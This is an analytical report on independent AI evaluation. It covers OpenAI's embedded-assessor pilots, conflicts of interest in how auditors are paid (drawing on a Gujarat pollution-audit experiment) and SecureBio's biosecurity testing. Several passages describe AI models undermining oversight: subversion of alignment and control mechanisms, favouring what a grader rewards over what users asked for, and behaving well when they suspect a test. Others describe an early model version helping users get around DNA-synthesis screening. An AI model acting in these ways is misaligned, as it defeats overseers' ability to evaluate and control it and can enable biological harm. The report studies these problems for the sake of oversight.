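OpenAI announced its programme on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Each group has its own assignment, and OpenAI decides what to show it based on what the assignment requires.

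| Evaluator and host | Task | Time and access | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess the risks of Anthropic's models | Ongoing; six people, with tools close to those of the company's risk team | METR's conclusions, with no veto but some redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Test four claims about models undermining their developers | Four months; six people, with selected models, training records and staff | Two reports, with redactions |
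| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | One report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
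| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training runs by examining models' inner workings | Interpretability researchers using Goodfire's own platform | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

These assignments are useful because a model might learn to cheat during reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for successful outcomes, and because METR can set its own priorities within the run it examines. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of the company's monitoring. But all four groups work on alignment and safeguards, so the programme is less varied than its number of assessors suggests. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's work is closer to consulting.

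Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to speak directly to employees. OpenAI lets Apollo talk freely only to people it has approved in advance. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if anyone else approaches an Apollo evaluator, the evaluator has to bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee who wants to report a problem that a manager has played down may well keep quiet. An approved list also makes it harder to repeat METR's 2025 check, which involved interviewing someone who had not seen the company's answers.

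Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Old messages show what people thought at the time, before anyone wrote an official account, and help an outsider learn which questions to ask.

**Redaction and delay.** OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce faces a further restriction. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models.

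This restriction removes much of the public benefit of giving evaluators inside access. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in an unreleased model, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, but the findings made public will cover only models that are already publicly available. OpenAI's protocols also provide for a period of "responsible disclosure" before publication, in line with its September request for time to fix problems.

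OpenAI makes the initial decision on every request for more access. If Transluce objects to a refusal or a redaction, it goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the same board committee. If that is not enough, it can also raise concerns with the committee directly. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

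**Cooling-off periods.** OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which restrict where someone may work for a time after an assignment. Charnock and colleagues recommend such periods mainly to protect trade secrets, since an evaluator who has seen one company's training methods could take them to a competitor. A cooling-off period that covered jobs at the company hosting the evaluator would also protect the evaluator's independence in cases like Anthropic's job offer to a METR team member.

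### Apollo's four months at OpenAI

The pilot at OpenAI with the most detailed public terms is Apollo's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. They will test four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
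2. Strong evaluations, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, someone could detect it.

The claim about training matters. Apollo and OpenAI found in earlier joint work that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader seems to reward over what users asked for. A model that learns to do this could also learn to get around anything that lowers its score.

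The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detection. If Apollo finds no subversion in the records of a model's work at OpenAI, that is reassuring only if the model's reasoning reliably reveals its intentions.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had set a slightly higher bar in October, under which strong evaluations should suggest that a model has no *propensity* for subversion. The pilot requires only that evaluations fail to elicit subversion. A model that recognises a test and behaves well would meet that requirement while still having the propensity. The difference matters because GPT-5.5 frequently suspected that it was in an alignment test.

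Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, and each will list the questions Apollo could not assess. For the work on training, OpenAI is providing selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, records of changes to the training, flagged behaviour and the computing power for independent tests. Researchers will be available to explain the material.

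Mowshowitz, citing Apollo's announcement, reports that Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week during training. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap, subject to redaction. If the logs are missing or outside the agreed scope, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to attest that the gap occurred. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account.

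Such a rule makes some sense, because employees misremember things and a casual remark can look like an official admission once it appears in a report. Requiring independent proof would also make Apollo's findings more reliable. But conversations are most valuable when an employee contradicts the official account, and that is when the company has most reason to withhold its attestation. The rule would be much less restrictive if Apollo could search widely for its own proof.

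*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, December 4, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". A clean result for that part would not show that the rest of the model's training was free of bad incentives, let alone the training of other models. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

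### Employee-like access as a promise and as a standard

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to the forum's conditions on access than any arrangement at OpenAI. The forum's signatories would allow redaction only to protect a few critical interests and only for a limited time, and neither company meets that condition. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment, and OpenAI has a similarly broad right under its agreement with Transluce.

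OpenAI's terms are better in some other respects. Transluce has editorial control apart from its two restrictions on publication, takes no payment and can reach a board committee. But it told readers that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the forum's letter two months earlier. Transluce presumably judged that a poor first pilot was better than none, and it intends to do a broader assessment in early 2027. OpenAI has not finalised the details, which gives Transluce a reason to stay on good terms with the company even though it is not paid.

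Apollo has likewise said that its pilot falls short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. This admission is some evidence of Apollo's independence, and OpenAI deserves credit for agreeing to let Apollo explain the limits of its work in public, a right Apollo regards as essential. Readers who know that an evaluator saw one part of one training run can at least avoid treating its report as a judgment on the whole company.

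Charnock and colleagues would go further than either programme, with continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. They would also have companies grant any request for information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and share that reason with the evaluator. To give findings more weight, they would make a senior employee formally accountable for the company's response and have the company publish which recommendations it will adopt. These proposals address the problem of influence that Apollo warned about, which access alone can't fix.

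The critics' main complaint is that OpenAI did not deliver what it promised. Von Arx asked people to imagine being an "employee" who has no Slack and may discuss company information only with approved coworkers. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots are valuable and the partners credible, and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but he also thinks the pilots don't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI didn't mention the pledge and presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, a separate agreement. To Mowshowitz, this looks like a retreat from the stronger commitment, though he hopes the pilots will lead to fuller access.

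OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns. It also says that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, stresses that the assessors are getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Caution is understandable when outsiders may come across trade secrets unrelated to their assignment.

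OpenAI could tell roughly what "employee-like" means from the access its own employees have, even though the field has no settled standard, as Anthropic also wrote in September. It could have given assessors the same access as a staff member who does similar work and explained any exceptions. It also had the forum's letter and Apollo's principles to work from well before it announced the pilots.

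The dispute sharpened in October, when OpenAI fired three safety employees. The three later said they worried that the company was backing away from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back", and argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access rather than a specific task.

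Korbak has reason to resent the company but knows from experience what outside investigators need. The timing of the dismissals does not establish that OpenAI fired the three over embedded evaluation, but it could make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator, especially when the evaluator may have to include OpenAI in the conversation.

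## Who pays the evaluator: a field experiment and its lessons for AI

Transluce takes no payment for its work at OpenAI, and METR takes none from any AI company. Other evaluators accept money from the companies they test, as auditors do in most industries. Some of the best evidence on whether this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors for about half the plants and kept the existing arrangement for the rest.

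### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler exhaust, and reports to the state's pollution control board. The rules looked strict because the board could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

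But audit prices were too low for many auditors to have taken all the measurements they reported. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out. Plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a plant could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000.

The experiment ran for two years and covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned plants to the old or new system at random.

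| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | Negotiated | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Re-checks | None until a surprise sample near the end | A random 20 percent of readings |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29 percent | About 5 percent |

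Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same spot. In the second year the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

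Under the old system, false readings clustered just under the limit. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7 percent of plants as over the limit, while the re-checks found 59 percent. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with only 19 percent of the re-checked readings. A number just under the limit attracts no attention, and an auditor can write it down without measuring anything. The new system reduced this bunching, but auditors still put 39 percent of dust readings in that band, compared with 14 percent in the re-checks.

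Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it. So the improvement can't be explained by more honest firms signing up for the new system.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, which is modest compared with how much plants differ from one another. Most of the drop was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

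The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cut their pollution were the dirtiest ones. They had the most to fear from an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened the plant with closure or cut off its utilities over 70 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for plants just above the limit.

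Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, exactly when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect. But they had not randomised this part and treat the evidence as weaker. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water.

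### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor has found a violation and can either report it or hide it. Leaving conscience aside, honesty is the better business decision when

p × R > q × V

Here *p* is the chance that someone exposes a false report, and *R* is the cost to the auditor of losing its reputation as a result. *q* is the chance that the auditor loses the client by reporting honestly, and *V* is the value of that client's future business.

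Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the client's future business is worth $4 million to the auditor, and an honest report has a 50 percent chance of losing it. Honesty then has an expected cost of $2 million. If a false report has a 5 percent chance of exposure, which would cost the auditor $20 million, the expected cost of lying is only $1 million, so the auditor does better by lying.

If a central body instead chooses the auditor and pays the fee, an angry client can complain but can't fire the auditor, so the chance of losing the work might drop to 2 percent. Honesty now costs the auditor $80,000 and lying still costs $1 million, so the auditor becomes honest without any change in character.

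The client could still bribe the auditor, and in this example a little over $900,000 would make lying profitable again. If re-checks raise the chance of exposure from 5 to 20 percent, the necessary bribe rises to more than $3.9 million. This is why Duflo and colleagues regard the parts of their reform as complementary. If auditors are re-checked but not assigned, they still want a reputation for leniency because it wins clients. Assigned auditors also need an adequate fee, or they can't afford to take the measurements.

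The inequality treats bias as a deliberate choice, but real bias may be less conscious. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others arguing that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat auditors changed their reports when their incentives changed, so at least some bias depends on how a market is organised.

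### Repeat business and side services

Credit rating agencies show why future business matters more than any single fee. A company that issues bonds usually pays the agency that rates them. Duflo and colleagues describe a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies rating the same companies, one paid by the issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In 2008 the New York attorney general and the agencies agreed to require issuers to pay upfront. An upfront fee keeps an issuer from withholding payment over a bad rating, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency.

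Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. Consulting fees give an auditor more reason to keep a client happy, and someone who looks only at the audit fee will miss this incentive.

After Enron's collapse, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. It also created a board to decide who may audit public companies, and to investigate and fine auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress left this out. In terms of the inequality, the law raised the chance and cost of exposure and reduced the side income, but it did much less to limit the client's power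 to choose another auditor.

### How AI evaluators are funded

METR has gone further than most evaluators in refusing companies' money. It is funded by donations and a small contract to advise the European AI Office, and its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, a large sum for this field. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) had announced about $17 million from a single philanthropic initiative, and its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought around $5 million for each of its three main lines of work.

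METR's rules on donors have also become stricter. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, an earlier post on behalf of METR, Barnes wrote that the organisation was open to donations from individual lab employees, as long as it excluded senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. Barnes also explained that METR needs so much money because it has to hire people who could otherwise work at the labs, where pay has been rising sharply. An evaluator that turns down company money and can't replace it may keep its independence but be unable to hire the experts it needs.

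METR still accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of AI companies' models. So does AVERI, the auditing institute run by Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but takes credits from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

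Credits are a smaller problem than cash, since evaluators can't pay salaries with them and need access to the model anyway. But Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives, and noted that several labs provided it for general research even when METR wasn't evaluating anything for them. Losing it would disrupt that research as well as evaluations. Evaluators could publish the value of the credits they receive from each company, so that readers could compare it with the rest of the evaluator's budget.

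OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation in cash, credits or both, though some decline it. It never makes payment depend on the results. That rule is sensible, but as with upfront payment for credit ratings, an evaluator may still worry about getting the next contract. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, the terms of the agreement are also confidential, so an evaluator might need OpenAI's permission to reveal its fee, which a sceptical reader would want to know.

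**Products and consulting.** Apollo Research promotes a monitoring product called Watcher on the same web page that announces its pilot at OpenAI. The effect on Apollo's incentives depends on who the customers are. If a frontier company became a large customer, Apollo would have a milder version of Andersen's problem. If the customers are ordinary businesses worried about their AI agents, Apollo has the opposite incentive, because alarming findings about models help to sell monitoring.

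Accenture is a closer match for Andersen. It advises businesses on using AI while evaluating Anthropic's models. A finding that Claude was unsafe could damage Accenture's relationship with Anthropic and scare off clients who had planned to pay Accenture to install Claude. However, because of its size, Accenture could survive losing Anthropic's goodwill more easily than a small nonprofit could. The severity of the conflict depends on how much of Accenture's income involves Claude.

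Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, has financial links to two frontier companies. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025, according to Dataconomy's *Goodfire zabezpieczył 50 milionów dolarów w finansowaniu serii A* (2025). In November 2026, the month OpenAI announced Goodfire's assignment, news broke that OpenAI had considered buying it. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman spoke with Goodfire several times while OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches over the summer. The talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

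The evaluation fee hardly matters next to a sale that large. If an unwelcome finding lowered the chance of a $5 billion sale by one percentage point, it would cost Goodfire's owners $50 million in expectation. Goodfire's job at OpenAI is mostly to help debug training runs, so it has less opportunity than an auditor would to go easy on the company. Its work may be very useful to OpenAI, but outsiders shouldn't count it as independent assurance. OpenAI includes conflict disclosures in its protocols for embedded assessors, and talks like these are an obvious thing to disclose.

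None of this shows that any of these evaluators has softened a finding. Before the experiment, people in Gujarat widely suspected that audits were unreliable, but only independent re-checks showed how unreliable they were. AI evaluators have not been tested in a comparable way.

### Other ways to pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to which each leading company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate each contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million, based on annual spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They also propose rotating assessors who work with a single company, accrediting qualified assessors and giving them a protected way to report interference.

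The biggest companies now spend well over $100 billion a year, so the same percentage would raise more today. But capital spending is an odd basis for the charge, because a developer that rents its computing power has much lower capital spending than the cloud company that owns the data centres, even if the developer builds the riskier model. Revenue or the computing used for training would track the need for evaluation more closely.

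A voluntary fund, which Koivula and Tlaie want the industry's own Frontier Model Forum to start, has a deeper weakness. No single company could fire an evaluator, but the contributors might all prefer a lenient one, and any of them could threaten to stop paying. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but it would require legislation, and someone outside the industry would still need to control how the money is spent.

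Brundage has suggested a simpler rule, that "auditees can pay but not select". This fits the inequality well. If a company can neither choose its auditor nor withhold the fee, it matters much less who pays. The Gujarat experiment can't confirm this, because it changed selection and payment together. Illinois will require large developers to commission outside audits from 2028. If companies pick their own auditors, the law will enlarge the market for audits without fixing the conflict of interest.

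A regulator could keep a list of qualified evaluators for each kind of risk, draw one at random and set a fee that covers the work. This is closest to the Gujarat reform, but the regulator would have to know enough to tell a capable evaluator from a cheap one.

Philanthropy needs no new law and already funds METR. Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and insufficient. METR's recent fundraising makes "insufficient" less certain, but one organisation's success doesn't show that donors can fund the whole field. Donors who give because they fear AI may also be more impressed by a frightening report than a reassuring one, which would give an evaluator that needs the next grant a reason to emphasise danger. But donors at least do not control access to the models. Insurers might also pay for evaluations, and they have their own reasons to want accurate ones.

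Independent funding can't fix an audit that examines the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. Those audits appear to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The paper warns that a badly designed system of assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

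### Where the comparison with Gujarat breaks down

Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so an auditor could risk upsetting one of them, but frontier AI has only a handful of companies. In autumn 2026 Apollo Research published assessments of models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and losing either company would seriously harm an evaluator in that position. Even under central assignment, an evaluator would know it was likely to be assigned to the same company again soon.

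A company that can't choose its evaluator can still obstruct the work. A pollution auditor needs to reach a chimney and a waste pipe, but an embedded AI evaluator needs staff to explain systems, find records and answer questions. A company that resents the evaluator can delay all of this. Assigning evaluators to companies would therefore require enforceable rights of access.

Having few evaluators may have one advantage. Duflo and colleagues note that reputation can matter more in a concentrated market, even when clients hire their own auditors. But they add that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

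Evaluators are also hard to swap. Assigning auditors at random made sense in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year and all did much the same job. SecureBio and METR have different skills, so it would be foolish to choose between them at random. An evaluator may also need months to learn how a company trains and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when auditors need time to learn about a client, as in financial audits. Longer assignments allow deeper work but give the two sides more time to become friendly, which Koivula and Tlaie's rotation is meant to prevent.

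The re-checkers would be scarce too. In Gujarat they came from colleges that never audited the plants in the study, so they weren't competing for the same clients. Most people who could properly check METR's or Apollo's work are at other evaluators or at the AI companies. Government institutes are probably the best candidates for the job.

Measurement is the hardest part of the reform to copy. Gujarat had a legal limit for dust, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team could test the same chimney with the same method. AI evaluators often have to make judgements that no measurement can settle. Apollo found that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved significantly less than earlier models, but Argon also mentioned much more often that it might be in a test, so Apollo had less confidence in the improvement. Another evaluator could record the same behaviour and have more confidence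 in it. Neither report would be false, so neither evaluator would have reason to fear being exposed by a second check.

A second team could still re-check the work behind the judgement by rerunning a sample of tests, reading some of the same transcripts and confirming that the evaluator did what it described. This would be worth paying for because many of Gujarat's false readings probably came from auditors who had skipped the measurements. METR's correction of the miscounted Anthropic survey shows that a second look can find errors in AI reviews too.

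Confidentiality makes tests harder to repeat, but technology can help. MINT Research reports that in August 2026 AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hid the test questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. A second evaluator could use the same arrangement to repeat a test without revealing the questions. In this pilot, though, some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, Google's own services helped to verify the enclave, and no safety score was made public. The method also suits a fixed set of questions much better than an investigation of how a company runs its training.

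Finally, Gujarat's auditors reported to a board that could cut off a plant's electricity, and the plants most likely to lose power were the ones that cut their pollution. Paying AI evaluators differently could make their reports more honest, but a company with an unfavorable report would still need a reason to act on it.

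## Testing for biological risk: SecureBio and the expertise required

Unlike Gujarat's pollution auditors, evaluators testing whether an AI model could help someone cause biological harm cannot measure the risk directly or compare it with an agreed limit. Causing such harm would take a long series of physical steps, and nobody can safely test the whole series. Evaluators therefore test harmless parts of it and use the results to infer the rest.

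What they would most like to know is the model's "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes as the change in people's capability or performance that results from access to AI. For a single task, that comes to

uplift = P(success with AI and the internet) − P(success with the internet alone)

Measuring both terms requires recruiting people, splitting them into groups and, for laboratory work, finding a laboratory. That takes far longer than the few weeks a company usually allows before a release. Most pre-release tests are cheaper substitutes that measure the model by itself. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that also evaluates Anthropic's models, uses several of them.

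### Questions written by virologists

SecureBio's best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions, some with images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped develop it. The questions cover methods that someone could misuse but leave out overtly hazardous material. Writing them requires years of laboratory experience, because the wrong answers must seem plausible to someone who has only read about the method.

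Each question comes with a list of statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no others. Five statements allow 32 combinations, so a random guess is right about 3 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent on an ordinary multiple-choice question with five options. The human experts faced the same format. According to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI and their colleagues.

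The expert baseline on the test is 21.6 percent. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 44 percent. A year later GPT-5.5 scored 52 percent, higher than every expert who had taken it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts the model that OpenAI released in November at about 61 percent.

A test like this is most useful while models do badly on it, because the company can argue that a model that scores below a virologist won't stand in for one. Once the model outscores every expert, the company loses that argument, and a further rise of nine points is very little evidence of danger. The research group Epoch AI found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most of the published multiple-choice tests for biological risk. No question set can show whether a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory or only means that the model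 is better at structured tests, a problem that a reader raised in a comment on SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*.

Refusals make the scores harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of SecureBio's questions about especially dangerous human pathogens, but it did better than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers would understate its ability, so SecureBio also reports scores for the answered questions alone, though those questions may well be easier.

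A model may also have seen the questions during training. To check for this, SecureBio keeps an unshared set of questions and looks at whether models do suspiciously worse on it than on its other questions. SecureBio gives developers only summary scores, so they can't train a model to pass particular questions.

### Experts in conversation with the model

Experts talking to a model can follow up on a strange answer, which a quiz doesn't allow. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. In one conversation, the model proposed a series of experiments for a given set of samples. Its plan largely matched a completed but unpublished study, which only someone who knew about the study could have noticed.

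The scientists also caught the model misreading a paper. It defended the false conclusion until the expert pointed out the error. A novice would probably have believed the conclusion, so mistakes like this reduce the model's usefulness to novices more than to experts.

GPT-5.5 tended to discuss concepts and withhold practical details. SecureBio judged that this probably limits its value to novices but might still help experienced people to choose a direction. SecureBio hadn't systematically tried to break the safeguards, so it couldn't say whether a determined user could get around them. Testing that requires specialists in elicitation, because a virologist who can recognise a dangerous answer may not know how to get the model to produce one.

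Refusals also interfered with the conversations, especially in two of the scientists' specialties. For its next flagship, OpenAI supplied a "railfree", or helpful-only, version. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, this version gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses, although it still needed human judgement.

### Planning laboratory work

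Other tests have the model do the computer side of laboratory work, such as writing code for a robot that moves liquids between tubes. In one, the model has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82 percent of the original tools' performance on average. The people who design and grade these tasks need to know both biology and software, because a run may fail due to a scientific mistake or a coding error such as a misplaced indent.

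The firm Sequitur Research tested GPT-6.2 Astra by simulating several weeks of laboratory work on three harmless organisms. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further instructions. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it does not yet have a threshold for a worrying result.

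Setting one would require a threat analyst's expertise more than a biologist's. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so someone has to judge which dangerous groups could gain access to one, and whether the steps the model handled well are the ones that have been stopping them. If an attacker's main obstacle is obtaining materials, a model that plans experiments very well may add little to the risk.

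Companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for hazardous sequences, and SecureBio tests whether a model will help a customer get around the screening. Its most consequential finding on GPT-6.2 Astra was that an early version, with its external filters switched off, refused only 2.1 percent of these requests. Earlier pre-release models had refused them all. SecureBio got access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request, and it released the model on November 17.

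The model had refused every request throughout when the production filters were on, so ordinary users would not have encountered the early version's weakness directly. But someone might bypass the filters, and a company may switch them off for trusted customers, so the model's own refusals still matter.

Those refusals can also change after the launch. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows models from ten developers on 542 prompts, some of which they should refuse and some of which they should answer. Most models were stable from early October to early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 percent of the harmless prompts to 57 percent. This change presumably helped biologists, but it also means that pre-release findings about safeguards can soon be out of date.

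### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, a team mostly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, measured uplift directly on tasks that need no laboratory. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Some of the novices could use several leading models from 2025, while the control group had only the internet.

Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. Almost 90 percent said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

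But the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices ignored good answers or asked poor questions, so their results reflected their own skill with AI as well as the models' knowledge. Ten participants did most of the written tests, switching between the two conditions, and some of the 57 had experience testing language models. The effect is large enough to be hard to dismiss, but a group of real beginners might get a different multiple.

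### Tacit knowledge and the Active Site trial

Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The instructions for a micropipette, a hand-held tool for moving tiny amounts of liquid, are to press the plunger, dip the tip and release. A beginner who follows them may release too quickly and draw in a bubble, or press too far and pick up too much liquid. The drop looks about right either way. An experienced colleague standing nearby would spot the problem at once, but a chatbot given only the beginner's typed question would not.

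*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an early attempt to test this kind of skill. Employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless marker. Early studies like this one had ten participants or fewer, too few to support firm conclusions.

The largest trial so far comes from Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports on 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group had the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind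 and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups. Their main measure, which they registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
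| Participants | 76 | 77 |
| Completion rate assumed in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Completion rate forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actually completed all three core tasks | 5 people (6.6%) | 4 people (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The respondents expected AI to more than double the completion rate in a wet lab trial, but the trial found no significant difference.

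This result doesn't rule out that AI helps. Only nine people finished, so chance could have reversed the order of the groups by changing one or two outcomes. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large handicap and a large benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, from a completion rate of 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, a trial like this would have detected the effect only 36 percent of the time. A statistician has to estimate this before a trial starts, and the planners of this one had assumed a success rate almost three times too high.

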